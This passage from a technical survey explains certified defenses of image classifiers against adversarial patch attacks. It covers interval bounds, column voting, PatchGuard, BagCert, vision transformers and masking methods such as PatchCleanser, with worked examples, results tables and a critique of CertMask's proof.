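If the location of the patch is known, each pixel under it ranges from 0 to 1 and every other pixel is fixed. Chiang and colleagues pass these ranges through the network using the interval bounds that also serve for L∞ certificates. If the inputs to a layer have ranges with midpoints c and half-widths r, the layer's weighted sums have ranges with

midpoints W·c + b  and  half-widths |W|·r

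Here W holds the layer's weights, |W| their absolute values, and b the layer's constants. At the first layer, r is ½ for a pixel under the patch and 0 for any other. Most networks then apply a function that never decreases as its input grows, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying this function to both ends of a range gives the new range.

Take the four-pixel picture (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9) again, and a network of two neurons that give the scores for "cat" and "dog":

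cat = x₂ + x₄  and  dog = x₁ + 0.5·x₃

The scores are 1.4 and 0.45, so the answer is "cat". Now let the attacker have a patch of one pixel.

| Patched pixel | Range of "cat" | Range of "dog" | Lowest "cat" minus highest "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.4 | 0.25 to 1.25 | 0.15 |
| x₂ | 0.9 to 1.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| x₃ | 1.4 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.7 |
| x₄ | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The smallest margin over all locations is 0.05. It is above zero, so no one-pixel patch can change the answer.

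The bounds can also fail to prove that a safe network is safe. Suppose the "dog" neuron also adds 0.1·x₄. Brightening x₄ raises "cat" ten times as much as "dog", so the attacker's best choice is black, which still leaves "cat" ahead by 0.05. But the bounds combine the lowest "cat" score, 0.5, with the highest "dog" score, 0.55, although the first requires x₄ to be black and the second requires it to be white. This gives a margin of −0.05, so the proof fails. Chiang's group avoid this in the last layer by bounding the difference between the scores directly, but the bounds still lose precision in the same way in earlier layers.

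Training on the worst margin makes the bounds tighter, but it is slow if every training step covers every patch location. For a small network on CIFAR-10 and 5 by 5 patches, this took 45.8 hours of GPU time and gave a certified accuracy of 22.0 percent. Using ten random locations per step took 0.8 hours and gave 18.6 percent. The time saved made it possible to train a larger network, which would have taken almost 15 days with all locations. The table gives the best results, which for CIFAR-10 come from the larger network.

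| Pictures | Patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 × 2 | 98.5% | 91.5% |
| MNIST | 5 × 5 | 92.0% | 60.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 × 2 | 65.8% | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 × 5 | 47.8% | 30.3% |

The networks had trained only on square patches, but the guarantees carried over fairly well to other shapes. For 25-pixel patches on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 29.0 percent against a line and 30.1 percent against a diamond.

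Sampling patch locations speeds up training, but the proof still has to cover every location. That takes 784 runs of the network for a 5 by 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image and 37,249 for a 32 by 32 patch on an ImageNet image. Each ImageNet run also takes much more computation, and the networks are deeper and the bounds looser. Chiang and colleagues thought their method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

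### Interval bounds for scattered pixels

An attacker who may change any k pixels has too many choices to go through one by one, but only the first layer's bounds need to change. No pixel value can change by more than 1, so a neuron's sum can't change by more than the total of its k largest weights, ignoring sign:

W·x + b ± (the sum of the k largest values in |W|)

In the original two-neuron example with k = 1, the shortcut lets "cat" fall to 0.4 and "dog" rise to 1.45, so the proof fails. Yet changing any one pixel is the same as placing a one-pixel patch, and the table above proves the network safe from that attack. The proof fails here because the shortcut allows a different pixel to be changed for each neuron.

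This affects convolutional networks most. A neuron in their first layer often receives only a 3 by 3 area, so with k = 10 the bound is computed as if the attacker could rewrite every neuron's whole input at once. Chiang's group enlarged the area to 11 by 11, but a plain network whose neurons receive the whole image still did better, with a certified accuracy of 25.6 percent against 13.8 percent on CIFAR-10 with ten altered pixels. Randomized ablation, which takes a vote over copies of the image that each keep only a few random pixels, reached 45.0 percent in the same test. On MNIST, interval bounds did better than ablation, with 86.8 percent against 29.2 percent.

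### Votes from narrow columns

Ablation doesn't require bounds on the network's internal values, which makes it easier to apply to large images. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) adapted it to patches. Each ablated image keeps one full-height column, s pixels wide, rather than scattered pixels, and the rest is blanked out. A column starts at each of the image's w horizontal positions, and any column that runs past the right edge continues at the left. A network classifies each column separately, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

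A patch m pixels wide overlaps a column only if the column starts at one of the patch's m positions or at one of the s − 1 positions just to the left. The patch therefore touches at most m + s − 1 columns. The other columns are unchanged, and so are their votes.

In the worst case, every touched column voted for the winner and now votes for the runner-up. Each such switch reduces the lead by two, because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one. The label is therefore safe if

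votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2(m + s − 1)

With 19-pixel columns, a 32-pixel patch touches at most 50 of the 224 columns in an ImageNet picture, so the winning label needs a lead of more than 100 votes for the prediction to be certified. If all 224 votes go to two labels, the winner needs at least 163.

Ablation can keep far more pixels when they are next to each other. With scattered pixels, it could keep only about 33 before a patch of this size reached half the remnants. A column 19 pixels wide keeps 4,256 pixels, and the patch reaches only 22 percent of the columns. Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks, where a patch can touch (m + s − 1)² blocks, but columns gave better results.

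The columns are few enough to label them all, so the vote count is exact and the certificate is certain. On CIFAR-10, this takes 32 runs of the network per picture instead of 10,000 or more, and removing the sampling error raised certified accuracy by about seven percentage points. Exact counting also lets the network abstain without weakening the proof. This matters on MNIST, where many columns are entirely black. Allowing abstentions and multiple votes there raised the best certified accuracy from about 22 to 53 percent.

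Against 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10, column voting certified 57.6 percent of pictures, with a clean accuracy of 83.8 percent. Interval bounds certified 30.3 percent, with a clean accuracy of 47.8 percent, and remained ahead only on MNIST. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi used larger pictures, 299 pixels wide, and a 42 by 42 patch, which again covers about 2 percent of the picture. They certified 13.9 percent of 1,000 test pictures, the first such result at this scale, but the classifier got only 44.6 percent of unaltered pictures right.

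The proof uses only the patch's width. A certificate for a 32 by 32 patch therefore also covers a strip 32 pixels wide that runs the full height of the picture, but it does not cover a patch 64 pixels wide and 16 tall, which has the same area as the square. In *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Metzen and Yatsura (2021) found that column voting's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell close to zero for a patch 12 pixels wide and 2 tall. Such a patch touches 15 of the 32 columns when each is 4 pixels wide, so the winning class would need a lead of more than 30 votes. Because an attacker doesn't have to use a square patch, Metzen and Yatsura don't regard column voting as a general defense against patches.

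Column voting gives no guarantee against faint changes to the whole image either, because these reach every column. When Levine and Feizi attacked their classifier with small L∞ changes, it did somewhat worse than an undefended network.

### Small receptive fields inside one network

Running a network once per column is slow, but an ordinary convolutional network computes scores for many positions in the picture in a single run and averages them at the end. A position's receptive field is the area of the picture that can affect its scores. In ResNet-50 it is 483 pixels wide, wider than the whole picture, so a patch can affect the scores almost everywhere. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked this network with patches covering 3 percent of ImageNet pictures. The share of positions with a wrong local answer rose by 24.5 percentage points, and the final answer was wrong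 for 99.9 percent of pictures.

The BagNet network has much smaller receptive fields, because many of its layers process each position without combining it with its neighbors. One version has receptive fields of 17 by 17 pixels and computes scores at 26 × 26 = 676 positions, about eight pixels apart. A 32 by 32 pixel patch can affect the scores at no more than (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 positions along each axis, or 36 in all.

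A single very large score can dominate an average, and attacks do produce such scores, so this isn't yet a defense. Clipped BagNet, one of the first defenses of this kind, squeezes every score u into the range from −1 to 1 with the function tanh(0.05·u − 1). The attacker can then give the wrong label a lead of at most 2 at each position the patch reaches. If the patch reaches 36 positions, the answer is safe when the right label leads by a total of more than 2 × 36 = 72 over the remaining 640.

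PatchGuard, the defense by Xiang's group, removes suspicious scores instead of only limiting them. It first sets negative scores to zero. Then, for each label, it finds the 6 by 6 window of positions with the highest total score for that label, deletes the scores in that window, and adds up the rest. It predicts the label with the highest remaining total.

The proof considers each possible patch location. An attacker can help a wrong label by raising its scores under the patch, but the defense deletes a window whose total for that label is at least as high as the total under the patch. The label therefore ends up with no more than it had outside the patch. To hurt the right label, the attacker can reduce its scores under the patch to zero, and the defense then deletes the label's best remaining window. Suppose that outside the patch the right label has a total of 100, including 20 in its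 best window, and the strongest rival has 70. The right label keeps at least 80 and the rival can't exceed 70, so no patch at that location can change the answer.

On ImageNet, PatchGuard reached a clean accuracy of 54.6 percent and a certified accuracy of 26.0 percent against patches covering 2 percent of the image. The undefended BagNet has a clean accuracy of 56.5 percent and ResNet-50 has 76.1 percent, so nearly all the loss in clean accuracy comes from the small receptive fields rather than the deleted windows. PatchGuard is also fast, taking 16.6 milliseconds per image in a test where ResNet-50 took 11.8 and column voting took 388.

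The operator has to choose the window size in advance. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) calls the guarantee brittle because it disappears if the patch is even slightly larger than expected. One precaution is to choose a larger window than the expected patch requires. On ImageNette, an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet, certified accuracy against patches covering 1 percent of the image was 89.0 percent with a window fitted to them and 86.0 percent with a window meant for patches of 4.5 percent. The precaution therefore lowers certified accuracy only slightly, at least on that set, but it still requires a correct upper limit on the patch size.

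### Counting only the votes within reach

Metzen and Yatsura's defense, BagCert, also uses small receptive fields, but it turns every local score into a vote of 0 or 1 for each label. They trained the network directly so that the correct label wins this vote by a wide margin, whereas earlier methods added voting or clipping rules after training. They also improved the proof by using the location of each vote.

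The rule for columns assumes that the patch lands where every vote was for the winner. Suppose the winner has 130 of 224 column votes and the runner-up has 50. The lead is 80, but the rule requires more than 100. At one patch position, however, the 50 columns within reach may have cast only 30 votes for the winner and 10 for the runner-up. The winner then has 100 votes outside the patch's reach and the runner-up has 40. Even if the runner-up gains all 50 reachable votes, its total is 90, which is still less than the winner's 100. If the same check succeeds for every rival and every patch position, the picture has a certificate.

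This change raised BagCert's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 18.9 to 22.9 percent without altering the network. On CIFAR-10 the gain was about three points, and BagCert certified 60 percent of pictures against 5 by 5 patches, with a clean accuracy of 86 percent. Its certified accuracy was at least 40 percent against 24-pixel patches of every shape from tall and narrow to short and wide. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures took about seven minutes.

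Further refinements of the proof have brought smaller gains. *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2023) combined three votes, one each from rows, columns and blocks, and checked every combination of results that a single patch could cause. The combination certified 57.8 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures against 5 by 5 patches, compared with 57.1 percent for column voting in the same paper's tests. Clean accuracy rose by about four points.

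### Vision transformers

The largest gains on ImageNet came from using a better network to label the columns. A vision transformer cuts the picture into small squares, turns each into a list of numbers called a token, and can combine information from any of the tokens directly. Salman and colleagues saw two advantages in this design. A transformer can relate the top and bottom of a column at once, whereas a convolutional network combines information from neighboring areas step by step. It can also skip the blank part of the picture, where a convolutional network does most of its computation. With squares 16 pixels wide, an ImageNet picture has 196 tokens, and a 19-pixel column touches only 28 or 42 of them.

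They left the voting rule and its proof unchanged. The table gives their results for 32 by 32 patches and the time needed to classify 1,024 pictures. ResNet-50 and ViT-S are similar in size, and ViT-B is about four times as large as ViT-S.

| Network | Width of columns | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19 pixels | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 s |
| ViT-S | 19 pixels | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 s |
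| ViT-B | 19 pixels | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 s |
| ViT-B | 37 pixels | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 s |
| ViT-B, every tenth column | 19 pixels | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 s |

Switching to a different type of network of about the same size raised certified accuracy by 13 points. Part of the improvement over the original 13.9 percent came from stopping training early, which Salman's group found keeps convolutional networks from memorizing their training columns.

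Widening the columns to 37 pixels means that a patch can reach 68 of them, so the winning class must lead by more than 136 votes. The network also labels wide columns more accurately, which nearly offsets the larger margin required, so clean accuracy rises by four points while certified accuracy barely falls. Using only every tenth column makes the method nearly ten times faster and slightly less accurate, but it is still about five times slower than an undefended ResNet-50.

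Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, improved the training. A network trained only on whole pictures does poorly on thin strips, so they narrowed its view in three stages while it also learned to label the pictures. The network first received about 60 percent of each picture and had to reconstruct a representation of the whole. It then received 30 percent and had to reconstruct 60, and finally received a single column and had to reconstruct 30. They also processed several separate columns in one run, which reduced the number of runs from the picture's width to the column's width. With 37-pixel columns, their version of ViT-B reached 41.7 percent certified accuracy and 78.6 percent clean accuracy.

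### Progress on ImageNet

The next table gives results for patches covering about 2 percent of the image. Lost accuracy is relative to an undefended ResNet-50 (76.1 percent) in the first four rows and an undefended ViT-B (81.8 percent) in the others. The last column gives the certified pictures as a share of those the defense classifies correctly without a patch.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Points lost | Certified accuracy | Certified share of correct answers |
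|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 26.6 | 7.1% | 14% |
| Derandomized smoothing (columns) | 44.4% | 31.7 | 14.0% | 32% |
| BagCert | 46.0% | 30.1 | 22.9% | 50% |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 21.5 | 26.0% | 48% |
| Salman and colleagues, 19-pixel columns | 69.3% | 12.5 | 38.3% | 55% |
| Salman and colleagues, 37-pixel columns | 73.2% | 8.6 | 38.2% | 52% |
| Chen and colleagues | 78.6% | 3.2 | 41.7% | 53% |

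The figures for derandomized smoothing are from a repeat of the experiment by Xiang's group and differ slightly from the original ones.

Between 2020 and 2022, the loss in clean accuracy fell from about 30 percentage points to about 3, which removes one of the main objections to using such a defense. The proofs improved much less. Since PatchGuard and BagCert, roughly half of the correctly classified pictures have had a certificate, and later gains in certified accuracy came mostly from classifying more pictures correctly.

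The other half may still be robust, because the proof assumes that the attacker controls every column the patch touches and can turn all their votes to the same wrong label. It makes this assumption even for a 19-pixel-wide column that overlaps the patch by a single pixel, though altering such a narrow strip may well not change the column's label.

### Keeping the right label near the top

Some systems show several answers, such as a shopping app that lists products resembling a photograph. For these, a weaker guarantee that the right label stays among the top k may be enough. PatchGuard can provide this guarantee. Against 1 percent patches on ImageNet, its certified accuracy is 32.3 percent for the top answer and 54.8 percent for the top five.

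Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models with Top-k Predictions*, found that this proof is needlessly weak because it compares the right label with each rival separately. In their example, "panda" has 9 votes, "cat" 4 and "dog" 4, and a patch can change three of the votes for "panda". That would leave "panda" with 6, and either "cat" or "dog" could rise to 7, so the separate comparisons can't rule out "panda" dropping to third place. But the attacker has only three votes to reassign, and bringing both rivals level with "panda" would take four, two for each. "Panda" is therefore certain to stay in the top two.

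CostCert does this calculation for every possible patch position. It finds the fewest extra votes that would push the right label out of the top k, and issues a certificate if the patch never reaches that many. Its advantage over comparing the right label with each other label separately is greatest for large patches. A patch that reaches more than half of the votes can lift any single label past the right one, so separate comparisons treat all 999 other ImageNet labels as if they could overtake it together. Against patches 96 pixels wide, which cover 18 percent of a picture, PatchGuard's certified accuracy is zero unless k is 1,000, which guarantees nothing because it includes every label. CostCert certifies up to 57.3 percent of pictures, depending on k.

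## Proving robustness by masking every place a patch could be

Column voting and small receptive fields lose accuracy because each vote or score depends on only a small part of the picture. Another approach is to hide the patch and run an ordinary classifier on the rest of the picture. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the defense blanks out one area after another and classifies the picture each time. If the masks leave no gaps, at least one of these masked views contains none of the patch, but it is hard to tell which one.

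### Masks that cover every position

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, give a formula for choosing the masks. For a row of n pixels, a patch p pixels wide and a budget of k masks, the distance s between neighboring masks and the width m of each mask are

s = (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up,  and  m = p + s − 1

With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the masks are 64 pixels wide and start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. Each starts 33 pixels after the previous one, except the last, which is shifted back to end at the picture's edge. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 63, so it hides any patch that starts at pixel 32 or earlier. A patch that starts at pixel 33 extends one pixel past the first mask, but the second mask also starts at pixel 33 and covers the whole patch.

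The same calculation for the vertical direction gives 6 × 6 = 36 square masks. Each covers 8 percent of the picture, and at least one of them completely covers a 32 by 32 patch at any of its 37,249 possible positions. The same masks work for a patch of any shape that fits inside a 32 by 32 square. Using fewer masks requires larger ones. With two masks per side, each has to be 128 pixels wide and hides a third of the picture.

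### Detecting a patch

The easiest guarantee to prove is certified detection, which means the defense either returns the right label or raises an alarm. The defense classifies the whole picture and each of the 36 masked views. If all 37 labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it raises the alarm.

Suppose a clean photograph of a stop sign gets the label "stop" in every masked view, and an attacker then adds a patch. One of the masks hides the whole patch. That view is identical, pixel for pixel, to the clean photograph under the same mask, so the classifier still labels it "stop". The attacker may control the label of the whole picture and of all the other views, but can't get a unanimous "speed limit", so the only possible results are "stop" and an alarm.

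To certify a labeled test picture, the defender therefore only has to check that the classifier labels all 36 masked views of the clean picture correctly. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works internally, so it holds for any network.

Minority Reports, an early defense of this kind, dates from 2020. Xiang and colleagues rebuilt it with a vision transformer and certified up to 74.3 percent of ImageNet images against patches covering 2 percent of the image. They say its main weakness is that an attacker can force it to raise an alarm every time. That may be acceptable if a person can take over, but a driverless car still has to choose an action after the alarm.

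### When the masked views of a clean picture disagree

The detection certificate fails if even one masked view of the clean picture gets a wrong label. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a transformer that classified 82.5 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly, and the agreement rule certified 69.3 percent. When they attacked pictures with at least one mislabeled masked view, using 32 by 32 patches, they almost always found a patch that produced a wrong label without an alarm. For this rule, a missing certificate therefore usually indicates a real weakness, not just an overcautious proof.

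HiCert also uses the classifier's confidence, based on the observation that confidence tends to be low when a masked view of a clean picture gets a wrong label. It raises a warning unless every masked view gets the same label as the whole picture with a confidence of at least τ, a threshold the operator chooses. A clean picture gets a certificate if every masked view with a wrong label has a confidence below τ.

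For example, 35 masked views of a stop sign might give "stop", while the last one hides most of the letters and gives "speed limit" with a confidence of 0.6. The agreement rule can't certify this picture, because an attacker could place a patch under that last mask and design it to turn all the other views into "speed limit" too, making the wrong answer unanimous. With τ = 0.8, HiCert would raise an alarm, because the last mask hides the patch and the attacker can't raise that view's confidence above 0.6.

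The general proof is similar. Suppose a patched picture gets a wrong label, and consider the view that hides the patch. If this view gets the right label, the two labels differ. If it gets a wrong label, the certificate guarantees that its confidence is below τ. HiCert raises an alarm in both cases.

An older method, PatchGuard++, uses confidence in the opposite way, ignoring a disagreeing view unless the view's confidence is above the threshold. It therefore raises fewer alarms and certifies fewer pictures. The table shows the results on ImageNet for 32 by 32 patches. The third column is the share of correctly classified clean pictures that set off an alarm. The last is the share of all pictures that have a certificate and, when clean, get the right label without setting off an alarm.

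| Rule | Certified detection | False alarms | Certified, right and silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, threshold 0.5 | 61.4% | 5.6% | 61.4% |
| Agreement only | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

With a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certifies nearly every picture that the network classifies correctly, but it also raises a false alarm on almost half of them. A threshold of 1 would certify everything and always raise an alarm, so a certified detection figure means little without the false alarm rate.

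The extra alarms have another benefit, because many of them fall on pictures that the network misclassifies even without a patch. Under the agreement rule, 37.9 percent of these misclassified pictures pass without an alarm, compared with 6.1 percent under HiCert at 0.8. HiCert also certifies about two thirds of these misclassified pictures, which guarantees an alarm for the picture itself and for any patched version that still gets a wrong label. Zhou and colleagues argue that a safety-critical system should accept the extra alarms in exchange for this benefit. That seems reasonable for a checkpoint where a guard can look again, but much less so for a car that would have to slow down for every second sign.

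On German road signs, certified detection rose from 74.3 percent under the agreement rule to 91.7 percent under HiCert at 0.8, with a clean accuracy of 97.5 percent.

### Recovering the right label in two rounds

PatchCleanser is designed for certified recovery, returning the right label despite the patch, without raising an alarm. A majority vote over the masked views can't guarantee this, because for most patch positions only one of the 36 masks hides the whole patch, so the right label may get only one vote. To find the view that hides the patch, PatchCleanser applies a second mask to the views whose labels disagree with the majority.

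1. Classify the 36 one-mask views. If they all agree, return their label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. Take each view that has a different label, and add each of the 36 masks to it in turn. If all the resulting two-mask views agree, return their label. If they disagree, discard this view and go on to the next one.
3. If no view passes, return the most common label from the first round.

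Suppose the classifier labels a patched stop sign "speed limit" in 34 masked views, "stop" in one and "yield" in one. The mask that produced "yield" leaves the patch visible. Adding the mask that hides the patch changes the label to "stop", so the two-mask views disagree and PatchCleanser rejects "yield". In the view labeled "stop", the patch is already hidden, so a second mask only hides more of an ordinary stop sign. If the classifier still recognizes the sign with each of the 36 second masks, all 36 labels are "stop" and PatchCleanser returns that label.

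The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. A pair can be the same mask twice, so this includes all the one-mask views. If the condition holds, PatchCleanser can't return a wrong label for any patched version of the picture. The proof rules out each of the three ways it could do so.

- **All one-mask views agree.** One of them hides the patch and is right, so the label they share is right.
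- **A minority view passes the second round.** One of the 36 added masks hides the patch, so at least one of the two-mask views is right. They all agree, so the label is right.
- **No minority view passes, and the most common label wins.** Suppose this label were wrong. The view that hides the patch has the right label, so it would be in the minority. All its two-mask views are also right, so it would have passed the second round, and PatchCleanser would have returned its label.

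The condition applies only to a clean picture with a known label. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses further masks to address camera pictures that may already carry a patch.

### What the masks cost

There are 36 single masks and 630 pairs of different masks, so certifying a picture takes up to 666 predictions. Classifying a picture usually takes far fewer, because the predictions for a clean picture mostly agree in the first round. With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser took an average of 672 milliseconds per clean picture, compared with 17 milliseconds for the undefended network. The 36 runs of the first round take up most of that time. An attacker can slow down classification by causing many of the predictions to disagree.

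Xiang and colleagues also describe a variant that avoids this problem. When two one-mask views, the current candidate and a challenger, get different labels, the variant applies both masks together. If the result gets the challenger's label, the variant replaces the candidate with the challenger. Otherwise it drops the challenger. The view that hides the patch is never dropped, because the picture under both masks is also free of the patch and gets the right label. Each of these comparisons removes one view, so the procedure takes at most 36 + 35 = 71 predictions. The variant has the same certified accuracy but makes more mistakes on clean pictures that have no certificate.

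PatchCleanser was faster still with only four masks, taking 79 milliseconds. Clean accuracy was 82.7 percent, about one point lower than with 36 masks, but certified accuracy fell from about 62 to 44.3 percent. Two of these large masks can hide up to two thirds of the picture, and the classifier has to recognize the object from the rest.

### Results on ImageNet

The table gives PatchCleanser's accuracy with 36 masks and three kinds of network. The clean accuracy is for masks sized to cover a patch that takes up 2 percent of the picture. ResMLP is a network that repeatedly mixes information between small squares of the picture.

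| Network | Undefended | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 82.3% | 81.6% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| Vision transformer | 84.8% | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| ResMLP | 80.2% | 79.4% | 58.4% | 53.8% | 50.7% |

Against 2 percent patches, the best column-voting result described earlier was 41.7 percent certified accuracy and 78.6 percent clean accuracy. Some of PatchCleanser's gain comes from a better starting network, which scored 84.8 percent undefended, compared with 81.8 percent for the column-voting transformer. But PatchCleanser also certifies a larger share of the pictures it classifies correctly, about 74 percent compared with roughly half for column voting.

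Recovery is harder to certify than detection, but Minority Reports gained almost nothing from being able to raise an alarm when Xiang and colleagues set it to a clean accuracy of about 84 percent. At that setting it certified only about 60 percent of pictures, roughly the same as PatchCleanser, which has to recover the correct label.

PatchCleanser's true robustness is probably somewhat higher than its certified accuracy. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, its certified accuracy was 63.6 percent, while its accuracy under attack was 77.2 percent when the attacker tried one random position and 69.9 percent when the attacker tried ten positions and optimized for longer. The undefended transformer's accuracy fell to 1.7 percent under the first attack and to zero under the second.

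Small objects are harder to certify because a mask may hide the whole object. Certified accuracy also varies between classes. It is 100 percent for hamsters and African hunting dogs, but 4 percent for screens and Appenzeller dogs. The ImageNet average is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work on a particular kind of object, such as a distant road sign.

### Larger patches and other shapes

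Like PatchGuard, PatchCleanser needs a correct upper limit on the size of the patch, and a larger limit lowers certified accuracy. PatchCleanser certified 46.1 percent of ImageNet pictures with masks for a 64 by 64 pixel patch, but only 20.5 percent with masks for a 112 by 112 pixel patch, which covers a quarter of the picture. Clean accuracy with the larger masks was still above 80 percent.

An attacker might also use a long, thin patch. A 1 percent patch on a 224 by 224 picture has at most about 500 pixels and can be anything from a 22 by 22 square to a line across the whole picture. Xiang's team showed that every such patch fits inside at least one of six rectangles. For example, a patch between 13 and 23 pixels tall can be at most 38 pixels wide, so it fits inside a rectangle 23 pixels tall and 38 wide. Using masks for all six rectangles, they certified 49.8 percent of 500 test pictures,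 compared with 68.2 percent when the patch had to be square.

Hiding two separate patches takes two masks, and certifying robustness to them takes four. On the same 500 pictures, PatchCleanser certified 45.8 percent against two 1 percent squares and 63.2 percent against a single 2 percent square. With a set of 36 masks, applying up to four at a time gives 66,711 different views of each picture, compared with 666 for up to two.

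### Training for the masks

The certificate depends on how well the network recognizes pictures with pieces missing, and training can improve this. Xiang's team blanked out two random 128-by-128-pixel squares in each training picture. The table shows certified accuracy with and without this step, for patches covering 2 percent of each ImageNet picture and 2.4 percent of each picture in the other datasets. SVHN is a collection of small photographs of house numbers.

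| Pictures | Network | Ordinary training | Training with random masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet | 41.6% | 53.0% |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 39.4% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 77.5% | 89.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet | 0.9% | 65.3% |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 18.4% | 71.7% |

The need for mask training was clearest on the house-number digits. Without it, both networks classified more than 96 percent of clean images correctly but had almost no tolerance for missing pieces. The ready-made transformer needed the training much less on ImageNet.

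The certificate fails if a single pair of masks causes an error, but random masks seldom fall where they do the most harm. Saha, Yu and colleagues therefore train on masks chosen to be as harmful as possible (*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, 2023). Trying all 666 combinations for every training picture would take too long, so their program finds the single mask that raises the network's error most, keeps it in place, and then looks for the most harmful second mask, though this may miss the worst pair.

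The change raised the certified accuracy of a vision transformer on ImageNet from 58.1 to 62.3 percent against 3 percent patches. For 2 percent patches, Lyu and colleagues report that a version of this training reaches 64.9 percent certified and 82.4 percent clean accuracy. The proof and the masks are the same as in PatchCleanser, so these gains come entirely from a classifier that is more accurate when parts of the image are missing.

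### Masking inside the network

PatchCleanser runs the whole network again for every mask. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces this repetition by splitting the network into two parts and masking between them. The first part runs once on the unmasked picture and produces a grid of features, which are numbers that describe the content of different areas. PatchCURE then applies the two rounds of masking to this grid, so only the second part runs again for each mask.

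This wouldn't work with an ordinary vision transformer, because its first layer already lets every square of the picture influence every other. The patch could affect the whole grid, and no mask would remove its influence. PatchCURE therefore restricts the first part of the network to small views, as PatchGuard does for a whole network. In one version, each square exchanges information only with the others in its own column of squares, which is 16 pixels wide. A 32-pixel patch can touch at most three of the 14 columns, so a mask three columns wide removes all its influence. The proof for PatchCleanser then applies to the grid just as it does to pixels.

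Where the model is split determines the trade-off between speed and robustness. Splitting before the first layer gives PatchCleanser. Splitting after the last layer leaves only an averaging step and a simple classifier to repeat, which takes hardly any time, but every layer then has a restricted view. The table shows how much restricting all 12 layers lowers accuracy before any masking.

| Network | View of each square | Clean accuracy | Pictures per second |
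|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vision transformer | whole picture | 83.7% | 192 |
| Restricted | 224 × 32 pixels | 79.4% | 195 |
| Restricted | 224 × 16 pixels | 77.4% | 190 |
| Restricted | 32 × 32 pixels | 72.7% | 167 |

The fastest versions of PatchCURE run at about the speed of an undefended network. Their clean and certified accuracy are 16 to 23 percentage points higher than those of earlier defenses with similar speed, such as PatchGuard and BagCert. Xiang and colleagues report that they also have higher certified accuracy than every slower defense except PatchCleanser. Splits in between give intermediate results, so an operator can choose the most robust version that runs fast enough on the available computer.

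### Can one round be enough?

Lyu and colleagues claim that CertMask, published at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, recovers the right label in a single round of masking. On ImageNet, they report a clean accuracy of 84.5 percent and a certified accuracy of 75.5 percent against patches covering 2 percent of the image, which is 13 points above PatchCleanser's certified accuracy.

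CertMask places its masks so that every possible patch lies wholly under at least k of them. It then classifies every one-mask view of the image. If all the views get the same label, it returns that label. If they differ and some label appears exactly k times, it returns that one. Otherwise it returns the most common label. The idea is that the k views that hide the patch will get the right label, which can then be identified by its count of exactly k.

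The paper proves four theorems about where the masks go. The first gives the condition for a mask to cover a patch. The second and third give the smallest number of masks that could cover every position once or k times, and the fourth shows that a simple arrangement needs at most twice the minimum. None of the theorems shows that the final vote returns the right label.

CertMask can return the wrong label even when one mask hides the whole patch. Suppose there are eight masks, k = 1, and an attacker has put a patch on a stop sign. One mask hides the whole patch, so the classifier labels that view "stop". A neighboring mask hides all but a thin strip of the patch, which is too little to fool the classifier, so it labels this view "stop" too. It labels the other six "speed limit". The views disagree and no label appears exactly once, so CertMask returns the most common label, "speed limit".

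A certificate could still be valid if some condition on the clean picture ruled this case out, as the two-mask condition rules out PatchCleanser's failures. The CertMask paper states no such condition. It defines certified accuracy as the share of pictures for which a certification procedure succeeds, but doesn't describe the procedure. Requiring the classifier to label every one-mask view of the clean picture correctly isn't enough, because the stop sign in the example can meet that condition. The theorems guarantee that at least k masks hide the patch, but the vote requires the right label to appear exactly k times.

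Masks that nearly cover the patch are also common in the arrangement behind the 75.5 percent. It uses masks 48 pixels wide and k = 6, and neighboring masks in a row are only about five pixels apart, so the nearest mask that fails to cover a patch may leave a strip of it only five pixels wide or less exposed. The right label can therefore easily appear more than six times without coming close to a majority.

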